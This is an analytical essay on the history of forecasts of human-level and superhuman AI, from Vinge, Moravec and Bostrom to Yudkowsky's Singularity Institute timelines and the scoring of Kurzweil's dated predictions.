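Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, based his range of 2005 to 2030 largely on the hardware trend. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline in "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence before the hardware matched a brain. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so thinking machines would arrive only once the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. He thought that computer networks,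 close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain might also produce greater-than-human intelligence.

*Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) describes a 1995 talk in which Vinge got the same range by supposing that matching a brain would take hardware 100 to 1,000 times better than what existed. If hardware performance doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold gain takes ten years and a thousandfold gain fifteen, so the hardware would arrive between 2005 and 2010. The other twenty years of Vinge's range allow for slow software development or a mistake about the brain.

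Vinge knew how large that mistake could be. In 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Some participants believed that the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, which could leave computers ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow a thousandfold by 2007 and ten-billionfold by 2042. Vinge thought that if the gap was as large as ten billion, the singularity might never come, because hardware progress would stall in the early 2000s when chips became too complex for people to design.

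In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) treated hardware and software separately. He estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gave 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as roughly an upper limit, because many neurons seem to duplicate each other's work, and took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower limit. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, and that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines that powerful.

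For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the brain's learning rules. He argued that there might be only two or three, because the cortex appears to be a general-purpose learner. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area learned to process vision. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the brain needs little built-in design, neuroscientists have less to discover. Bostrom made "a wild guess" that they would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012.

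In his abstract, he promised a case for superhuman AI arriving within the first third of the 21st century. In a postscript of March 2008, he said he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. The abstract was therefore not a forecast for 2033, though it was easy to read as one.

### How an error moves the date

Because the formula uses a logarithm, a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has a much smaller effect on the date. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by about ten doublings, or 15 years at 18 months per doubling. Moravec and others saw this as a strength, since a forecaster could be badly wrong about the brain and still predict the right few decades.

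But published estimates differ by much more than a factor of 1,000. Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). That year a Swiss project called Blue Brain set out to simulate part of the cortex in fine biological detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹. The table applies the formula to each figure, starting from 500 MIPS in 1998.

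| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹² | 2009 | 2014 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2012 | 2019 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2016 | 2024 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 2022 | 2034 |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 2039 |
| Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2033 | 2051 |

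The dates run from 2009 to 2051, and each uses a brain estimate and a doubling time that a reasonable person could have defended. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the threshold is further away. Lengthening the doubling time from 12 to 18 months adds five years in the top row and eighteen in the bottom row.

Muehlhauser reviewed the method in 2015 and put very little weight on it. Besides the disagreement about the brain, he pointed out that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware and powerful hardware can make up for crude algorithms, so there may be no single threshold for a trend to cross. He added that every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software seemed to be based on intuition. That description fits the twenty years Waltz allowed and the fifteen Bostrom allowed.

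### The hardware arrived roughly on time

After Moravec's early miss, the hardware forecasts did well. In his 1988 book, he expected a supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010. The US Department of Energy ordered one that fast for 2000, and in 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator was more than three times as fast. In October 2005 Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. It had passed Moravec's 1998 threshold within the range of dates Bostrom had given.

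| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988), supercomputer | 10¹³ | About 2010 | 2002 at the latest |
| Bostrom (1998), supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| IBM's plan as of 2000, supercomputer | 10¹⁵ | About 2005 | 2008 |
| Bostrom (1998), supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec (1998), home computer | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030 | Mid-2020s, on a generous count |

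The 2008 machine was Roadrunner at Los Alamos, the first to sustain a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. The 2018 machine was Summit at Oak Ridge. From the end of 1997 to 2018, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the two rates Bostrom had assumed. The trend lasted longer than the fifteen or so years for which he had trusted it.

The result for home computers depends on which operations one counts. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in the mid-2020s could do more than 10¹⁴ of the simple, low-precision operations that neural networks use per second. Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and by that measure a home computer's main processor was still too slow by a factor on the order of 100.

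### The wait for software

Human-level AI did not follow when computers passed Moravec's threshold. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a computer had passed it but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and he reported much the same in 2008.

Moravec never expected anyone to devote a supercomputer to imitating one person when, as he put it, "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. But Muehlhauser cites a calculation by AI Impacts that by 2015, on Moravec's estimate of the brain, people could rent a brain's worth of computing for about $3 an hour, less than half the American minimum wage. Nobody had a program that could use that computing to do an ordinary person's job. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought that software would be the main obstacle.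 As an example, he noted that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain long before, but engineers still couldn't build a tiny robot that survives outdoors and finds its own energy.

Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience, but neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules by 2012, and AI researchers turned out not to need them. He had doubted backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, because he thought it worked on networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. In 2012 a network with about 650,000 neurons, trained by backpropagation on two graphics cards, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The large language models of the 2020s also learn by backpropagation.

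This is also the best evidence in Moravec's favor. Backpropagation was decades old, and it began to work well on hard problems once researchers had much more computing power and data. Muehlhauser notes that people often credit deep learning's progress to how well its algorithms suit graphics chips, and asks how much of the credit should go to hardware. Hardware probably deserves a lot of it, though researchers also had to improve the algorithms. In 1998, someone who looked only at computing power would have had a better idea of where progress would come from than someone waiting for a theory of thought.

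Moravec anticipated how companies would build these systems. He expected factories to train programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. But he based his date only on the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and developing one can take far more. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that was well short of human level, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have taken Blue Gene/L nearly forty years.

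These forecasts differ in the length of the wait. Moravec's 1978 forecast, which assumed that software would keep pace with hardware, was clearly wrong. As of December 2026, Waltz's date of 2037 and Vinge's of 2030 could still prove right, and both look far more reasonable than they would have in 2010. In 1998, Moravec also expected a longer wait than his hardware date suggests. He compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048.

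### Yudkowsky's series

Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the hardware trend after computers reached the human level. In November 1996 he was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson on a mailing list for the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Hanson had suggested that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research, it will double every two "subjective" years, meaning years as those computers experience them. He concluded that computer power would then go to infinity in four years.

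Suppose AI researchers as capable as human ones take two years to double the speed of computers. They move onto the new machines and think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, because each term is half the one before. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times faster, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains.

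This result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each one instead takes *d* times as much thinking as the last, each interval is *d*/2 times as long as the one before, and the total is 2 ÷ (1 − *d*/2) years. If *d* is 1, this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and if *d* is 1.5 it gives eight. If *d* is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary Moore's law, the rate the chip industry had already achieved. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong when he told Hanson that his argument worked no matter how the difficulty scaled up.

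The series also depends on every part of the work speeding up. If building and testing a new chip takes three months however fast its designers think, no doubling can take less than three months. Computers would still become up to 16 times faster every year, but their speed would never become infinite.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) used calculus to explore the same question. If each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, then speed becomes infinite at a finite time. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. He was surprised to find that speed still becomes infinite at a finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. He considered the assumption that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed "surely too optimistic", since new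 discoveries often make old ones obsolete.

The date for Yudkowsky's series changed between versions of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced two days after the exchange with Hanson. Hanson's *Singularity* (1998) quotes a version in which computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035". The better-known year, 2021, appears in a later version quoted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). AI Impacts lists 2021 as the date of the singularity and dates the essay to 1996, but in the passage itself 2021 is the year when computing speed matches an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, so the series would end in about 2025. If computing speed doubles every two years, reducing the assumed ratio of brain to computer power by a factor of 128 is enough to move the date from 2035 to 2021.

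By 2021 computers had passed most estimates of the brain's power, but no AI could do the work of a chip engineer, so the series never started. The calculation had assumed that a computer as fast as the brain could do a human researcher's work. Hanson had objected to this the day after Yudkowsky's message, writing that "computer power does not equal smartness".

In 1998 Hanson added that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over the previous half century without a proportional fall in the doubling time, so it was unclear why adding artificial researchers would speed up the trend in proportion. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. The feedback Yudkowsky described was therefore partly in place, and it had produced exponential growth but no explosion. Yudkowsky later doubted that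 research speed simply follows computer speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from 2008, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and thought it would be very wrong to expect their progress to drop to its 1998 level.

Yudkowsky gave up much of the calculation in his reply to Hanson in September 1998. He wrote that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it did "not describe a plausible situation", partly because nothing justified assuming that the doubling would continue forever. He still thought it too pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought.

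He then offered an estimate that barely depended on the hardware trend. He thought he could have a transhuman AI running within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. With substantially less computing power, using a large part of the existing Internet, it would probably take ten years, which from September 1998 meant 2008. He thought the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

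## 1999 to 2001: how the Singularity Institute arrived at 2008 or 2010

In September 1998 Yudkowsky guessed that a transhuman AI would probably take ten years. A year later, in a mailing-list post titled *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" that put the singularity on January 8, 2008. In the timeline, little happens until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which did not exist when he wrote the post, asks to borrow the world's spare computing power. The institute's seed AI starts on January 8. By nine that morning it is rewriting itself, by ten it has taken over a small nanotechnology lab in the institute's basement, and at two in the afternoon the singularity occurs across the planet.

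He did not claim to expect this. His actual estimate in 1999, which he later quoted in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, was 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for a nanotechnological war. Yet the institute's best guess, published in 2001, was much closer to the hope than to that estimate.

### A target taken from nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity* on January 1, 2000, in a post titled *SITE*, writing, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." He arrived at this year using what he called CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". This was his estimate of when a technology would arrive if progress kept to its current pace, nobody intervened, and none of the other technologies on his list arrived first. He gave 2020 for AI, 2010 for nanotechnology, and 2040 for uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer.

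AI would have to arrive ten years early to come before the nanotechnological war he feared, and he thought money and effort could speed it up by that much. Uploading would have to arrive thirty years early, which he considered basically impossible.

The plan's 2010 date is therefore the year he expected nanotechnology, and was not based on the state of AI research. He started from a 1995 magazine article in which Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, predicted it for 2015, then moved the date earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large investments. Elsewhere in the plan, he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005. He admitted that he was not explaining where his numbers came from, and said he might do so someday on a separate page.

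Yudkowsky gave more of his reasoning in a 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes. He wrote that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and could place single atoms with probes. He knew of a graph projecting that the smallest things people could manipulate would shrink to single atoms in about 2035, but he rejected it because researchers had already spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms. That took only 35 atoms, while a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²². The founders of AI had reasoned similarly from programs that played rudimentary chess.

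Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians, some of whom were more cautious about when nanotechnology would arrive. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, says it could arrive in as little as ten years, but David Krieger, who wrote that answer, personally guessed 20 or 25. Krieger also reported the view of another member, Tim May, that the main barrier was finding profitable uses for the intermediate steps, so that investors would pay for the next ones. Even Krieger's 25 years have now passed. The plan's only argument for finishing an AI by 2010 was that nanotechnology would be a threat by then.

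### From an industry to one team

In the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a private effort would probably be too slow, and that a true mind was "simply too complex" for any one project with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers around the world to write the core software and companies to build an industry on it, beginning with tools that help programmers find bugs. That industry would carry the work through fourteen stages, from a new programming language to "Transcendence". He thought he needed about $100,000 to begin, and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. This would pay for two full-time programmers, who he warned were unlikely to bring about the singularity.

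Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute that July. By September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He added a note to the plan explaining that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, and that the AI industry might be unnecessary. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in the second version of the design document *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

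Eight months after writing that no single project could do it, he was part of a single project that planned to. The note mentions the design document, but no experiment or working program that could have justified the change. It keeps the old plan as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than expected. It did, but the institute never went back to the old plan.

### Four reasons for 2008

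In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, who had followed Yudkowsky's writing for some time, pointed out on a mailing list that the predicted date kept getting closer. It had been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008.

The first of these dates was ordinary for the Extropians. Hibbert and colleagues report that 2035 was the most common guess for the start of the singularity, and support it with a hardware calculation. They estimate that the brain processes 10¹⁷ bits a second. In 1998, the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 personal computers, which together processed about 2 × 10¹² bits a second. Closing that 50,000-fold gap would take about 31 years at one doubling every two years. The result is 2029, which is close enough to 2035 to show where guesses in the 2030s came from.

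Yudkowsky gave Fehlinger four reasons for moving to 2008. He now believed he had worked out how to build the seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers, whereas he had earlier pictured the whole human race linking its computers to build it together. He had cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent. Finally, he used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, but now he asked when he needed to act if he wanted to do something before the singularity.

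The cut in the estimated computing power required is enough to account for nearly the whole change. A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings, or 15 years at one doubling every 18 months, and a factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings, or 20 years. In his earlier calculation, computers would match the brain in 2021. Subtracting 15 to 20 years gives 2001 to 2006, so on the new estimate the hardware already existed or would exist within five years.

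His argument for the cut was that nerve cells are slow. They fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only a few hundred steps in a row each second and must do an enormous amount of work in parallel at each step. A spreadsheet does not involve much computing, but it would also need massive parallel power on a processor that ran at 200 steps a second. If human thought is mostly a chain of steps like a spreadsheet's, a fast chip could do it with far fewer operations than the brain uses.

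This explains how the brain could waste a lot of its power, but not how much it does. Some of the brain's work is parallel by nature. The retina, for example, has to process about a million points of an image at once, which takes as many operations on a fast chip as on slow cells. Yudkowsky offered no measurement to support 1,000 over 10 or 100,000.

Still, the result was not outlandish. If the brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second, his cut lowers the requirement to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, the two figures Moravec had published. Supercomputers had passed both by 2005 and no human-level AI followed, so an error about hardware can't be the main reason 2008 was wrong. Once he believed the hardware was nearly fast enough, the date depended almost entirely on how soon someone could write the software, and his only evidence about that was his confidence in his own design.

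His fourth reason concerns when to be ready for transhuman AI, and is not evidence of when it will arrive. Someone who needs to prepare for it, and who gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2008 and a 50% chance by 2020, might sensibly aim to be ready by 2008, because a 10% chance of being too late is already uncomfortable. But 2008 is then their deadline for preparing, and calling it the expected date of arrival moves the forecast twelve years earlier. Yudkowsky did tell Fehlinger that his range still went up to 2020. He added that 2025 now seemed so "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date that Fehlinger could rely on the singularity by then.

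### The best guess of 2001

In a 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky distinguished a target from a forecast, writing that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur but had a "target date". He would have liked the date to be 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He wrote that the institute would like to finish in 2008 or so. That same year, the institute also gave 2008 as a forecast, saying its AI would probably reach transhumanity in 2008 or 2010.

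| Date of statement | Year given | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 2008 | A hope |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | A target |
| January 2000 | 2020 | A forecast if nobody intervened |
| January 2001 | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | A forecast, based partly on when he needed to act |
| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | The institute's best guess |
| October 2001 | 2008 to 2010, with nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020 | A forecast with probabilities |

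A target can reasonably become a forecast if the project starts to succeed. A builder who aims to finish a house by June can begin to predict June if the roof is on by March. But in January 2001 the institute had no engineers and had not yet begun to take donations. Between the plan and the best guess, the estimated arrival date for AI had moved a decade earlier, while the new developments were a design document and a small nonprofit.

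Yudkowsky later explained that he made the range by starting with his real guess, around 2008 to 2015, and widening it until the singularity no longer seemed very likely to fall outside it. He moved the start three years earlier and the end five years later.

This procedure tends to give ranges that are too narrow. People who start from a number and adjust it usually stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible, which psychologists call anchoring. The stopping rule is also loose. An event with a 25% chance is "not very likely", so someone could stop while there was still a 25% chance that the true date was later than the range, not counting the chance that it was earlier. The method also treats the two sides alike, although a project that begins in 2001 can finish only a few years early but any number of years late.

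By comparison, a forecaster in 2001 might also have seen an even chance of transhuman AI within ten years, but had no idea whether the work was nearly done. If that forecaster therefore gave it the same chance of arriving in each year that it had not already arrived, there would have been a 25% chance left after twenty years, for dates after 2020.

In October 2001 Yudkowsky described his estimate of when the singularity would arrive as a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming no nuclear war or similar upheaval. The next day he wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". He called it absurd to project a singularity in 2050, but accepted that he might be wrong.

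The institute's sentence has no percentage, but these posts do. Yudkowsky's 90% on the same range gives him a Brier score of 0.81. The forecaster in the comparison gave the actual outcome about five times as much probability as Yudkowsky did.

Yudkowsky made his forecast conditional on funding, but even without any organized drive for the singularity, he extended his range only to 2025. By his own account, a complete failure of the institute would have delayed the late end of the range by five years. No AI had surpassed humans overall by the end of 2025, so a lack of funding would not explain why the forecast failed. His remark about 2050 has held up better. That date is still ahead, and many more people in 2026 than in 2001 consider it late.

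Dan Clemmensen gave an earlier date than Yudkowsky, saying he was "still on track for 2006". He put most mainstream projections between 2020 and 2050, and thought newer ones were moving to between 2015 and 2020. Another member, Spike Jones, expected to wait about fifty years. When someone suggested that young people might expect faster change, Clemmensen pointed out that he was in his fifties and expected the singularity sooner than Yudkowsky, who had just turned 22.

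A mailing list devoted to the singularity is a poor place to look for typical opinions, because people who expect it soon have the most reason to join and post. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that predictions of AI are probably too early by something like decades, especially when people volunteer them and belong to a group selected for optimism. Both conditions apply here. A member who expected the singularity in 2008 could easily feel moderate next to one who expected it in 2006.

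Later lists have often garbled the 2001 forecast. Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* gives only the early end of the range. An entry titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, in an online archive of failed AI predictions, presents the forecast as Yudkowsky's own guess about when the seed AI would be "going critical", which suggests the start of rapid self-improvement. The institute's hedged estimate was for when its own project would reach transhumanity, and it included a condition about funding that the entry leaves out. The entry also credits the quotation to *Creating Friendly AI*, a 2001 document, via Garfinkel's post, although Garfinkel quotes the institute's wording.

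By April 2004 the institute had stopped naming a year. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) places the singularity "in the next few years or decades".

### What the institute built

The institute's most concrete project was Flare, a programming language for writing the seed AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, work began in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, and the institute canceled it in 2003. Garfinkel quotes the documentation's predictions that Flare would let programmers solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language, and that people who merely learned to read it would think about programming differently.

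The rest of the work was theoretical. *Coding a Transhuman AI* reached version 2.2 in September 2000, and Yudkowsky described it as the first serious attempt to design an AI that could become smarter than humans. In 2002 he finished a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long chapter on how the parts of a mind fit together. He later wrote beside the chapter's title on his website that he no longer considered its theory useful. By 2005 he was recruiting programmers to work from a successor theory that he considered much deeper, but the institute never produced a seed AI.

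In the plan, Yudkowsky named Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko had found new strategies for a game and new ideas for chip design. Yudkowsky hoped to match or exceed it, but it was about twenty years old and he did not have its source code. Theories of mind are hard to test without building something, and he had no intermediate result he could use to judge whether his own design was any better.

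He also wrote that creating a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of brilliant programming, and was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Later events did test this claim. The large language models of the 2020s come fairly close to the description he rejected, with a lot of data added. Engineers have worked hard on them, but mostly on training bigger networks efficiently, and nobody designed the models' abilities part by part. If his view had been right, a gifted designer might have built a seed AI early with a cluster of cheap computers. It was largely wrong, so his progress on the design was almost no evidence of when superhuman AI would arrive.

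Between 2000 and 2003, according to the *Timeline*, Yudkowsky also came to realize that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If so, finishing an AI as fast as possible could cause the disaster he had wanted to prevent. According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute turned to identifying and managing the risks of AI in 2005, though its tax filings kept the original mission of creating an AI until 2006. By 2011 the institute described itself as the only organization dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

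This change only partly excuses the forecast. An organization that slows down for safety will naturally miss its date, but the institute was not close to finishing when its aim changed. The change therefore explains why it stopped trying, but not why 2008 was unrealistic in 2001.

### No time for delays

People commonly underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked university students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted about 34 days, or about 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took about 56. Their worst case was too optimistic because they had started from a plan in which things went well and then added some trouble. Yudkowsky's widened range was too optimistic for much the same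 reason.

The institute ran into this kind of delay almost immediately. It began accepting donations nearly nine months after its founding, and Flare started three months after that. The institute was still looking for an executive director in the spring of 2003 and didn't announce one until March 2004, less than a year before 2005, the early end of the range. None of these delays was unusual for a new nonprofit, so a forecast could have allowed for them.

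The number of steps in a plan also affects how likely it seems to finish on time. If each of the plan's fourteen stages independently had a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them would is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. With three stages, the same calculation gives 73%. Real projects can sometimes make up lost time, so the true figures would be less stark. But describing the same work as three big steps triples the estimated chance of success without making the work any easier, because it hides places where the plan can go wrong.

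The institute was short of money throughout. Yudkowsky had mentioned needing a hundred million dollars a year for a reasonable chance of superhuman AI by 2005. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign that matched donations to the institute up to $100,000 in total.

An outside estimate would have started from a base rate, meaning how often comparable projects succeed. By 2001, people had been trying to build a general AI for about fifty years, many of them in larger and better-funded groups, and none had succeeded. That record suggests that a new team with an untested design should have given itself only a small chance of success within ten years, and that "probably" was far too strong.

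### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Garfinkel brought up these forecasts in 2022 because Yudkowsky was by then saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel concluded that people should give this estimate no more weight than they would give that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He argued that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic predictions too confidently and to overrate his own insights. The nanotechnology forecast seemed especially relevant, since there too Yudkowsky had predicted, with a confidence few others shared, that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

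Defenders objected that anyone could compile such a list about almost any prominent thinker. The objection is fair if the list is used to measure how often Yudkowsky is wrong, and Garfinkel had conceded that he picked the examples for being bad. One defender added that people who never make large claims have clean records, so people who do original work will have mixed ones. That seems true, and it is a reason to take someone's ideas seriously, but it doesn't justify trusting their probabilities, which is what Garfinkel was writing about.

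Yudkowsky's age came up repeatedly. He was 20 when he published the plan, and one commenter compared his early forecasts to the silly things people write in high school. Garfinkel had anticipated this objection. He did not think 20 was all that young, and noted that Yudkowsky had already thought a lot about the subject and was deeply involved in the community that discussed it. Yudkowsky also acted on his forecasts by founding an organization, which makes them less like high-school writing.

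Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have the same name. This disavowal is good evidence that he no longer holds those views, though the failed forecast remains on his record. It also doesn't cover everything Garfinkel criticized, such as the 2005 recruiting page where Yudkowsky promised a deeper theory and expected a very small team to succeed with it. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he still pictured a small group having a few deep insights and building a self-improving AI in a basement. He had dropped the date by then but still held much of the belief that had made an early date seem possible.

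Other defenders pointed out that the institute had called its estimate only a guess. One of them thought the range of 2005 to 2020 sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one, and that 2020 had not been a crazy guess in 2000. This is reasonable judging by the institute's sentence alone, but Yudkowsky sounded more confident than someone who was only guessing in his posts of October 2001, where he gave the figure as nine-tenths and called 2050 absurd.

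Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of these mistakes. A defender cited *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, in which Yudkowsky makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" and his 1999 forecasts. Yudkowsky excuses the futurist for giving no probabilities by saying that almost nobody did at the time. The excuse is weak, because he was giving them himself within months. In the January 2000 plan, he put probabilities on the arrival of nanotechnology and wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". He knew how to state his uncertainty in 2000 and 2001, but he greatly underestimated it.

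Yudkowsky has since become reluctant to give dates, and has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". This protects him from making another wrong prediction like 2008, but it also makes it hard to check whether his judgment about timing has improved.

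## 1999 to 2026: Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions and their scores

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and speech recognition, published far more dated predictions than Yudkowsky, which makes him easier to score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made hundreds of claims about the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 94%, partly because scorers chose different predictions and partly because they interpreted the same ones differently.

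### The law of accelerating returns

Moravec extended a single trend, the falling price of computing, which Kurzweil treated as one case of what he called the law of accelerating returns. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) applies the law to every information technology, including wireless networks, DNA sequencing and brain scanning. Kurzweil says their capacity and value for money improve exponentially, regardless of wars or recessions.

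He also expected the trend to outlast any one kind of machine. Each kind improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and engineers look for a replacement. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they moved to transistors and then to integrated circuits. By Kurzweil's count, Moore's law was the fifth such stage since the US census of 1890, and three-dimensional chips would be next.

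Finally, Kurzweil thought the rate of growth was also growing. If computing power doubles once a year, it grows about a billionfold in 30 years. If the number of doublings per year also doubles every 20 years, those 30 years contain about 53 doublings instead of 30, and the result is seven million times larger.

The evidence for this extra acceleration was weak. A software engineer who reviewed Kurzweil's record in 2022 argued that the upward bend in his curve depended heavily on one data point from before silicon chips. Chip engineers around 2000 expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop making processors much faster, and this happened within a few years. Later gains came mostly from running many processors in parallel.

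Kurzweil also applied his law of accelerating returns to medicine. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the rise did not accelerate.

### What he predicted

| Year described | Book | Computing power | Machines and society |
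|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1999 | $1,000 buys a trillion calculations a second, and a supercomputer matches the brain at 20 quadrillion | People dictate most text, cables are disappearing, eyeglasses contain displays, and cars drive themselves on intelligent highways |
| 2019 | 1999 | $4,000 buys as much as one brain | Virtual reality includes convincing touch, computers do most of the driving, and household robots are everywhere |
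| 2029 | 1999 | $1,000 buys as much as 1,000 brains | Computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests, and almost nobody works in farming, manufacturing or transport |
| 2029 | 2005 | Hardware and software are good enough to emulate human intelligence | Computers pass the Turing test |
| 2045 | 2005 | The machine intelligence created that year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005 | The singularity |

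In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil uses "singularity" for a transformation that comes sixteen years after computers match people, so he needs two dates rather than Yudkowsky's one.

### The scores

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. The first two groups add up to 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment of the same book, in which he counted 108 predictions and marked 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct.

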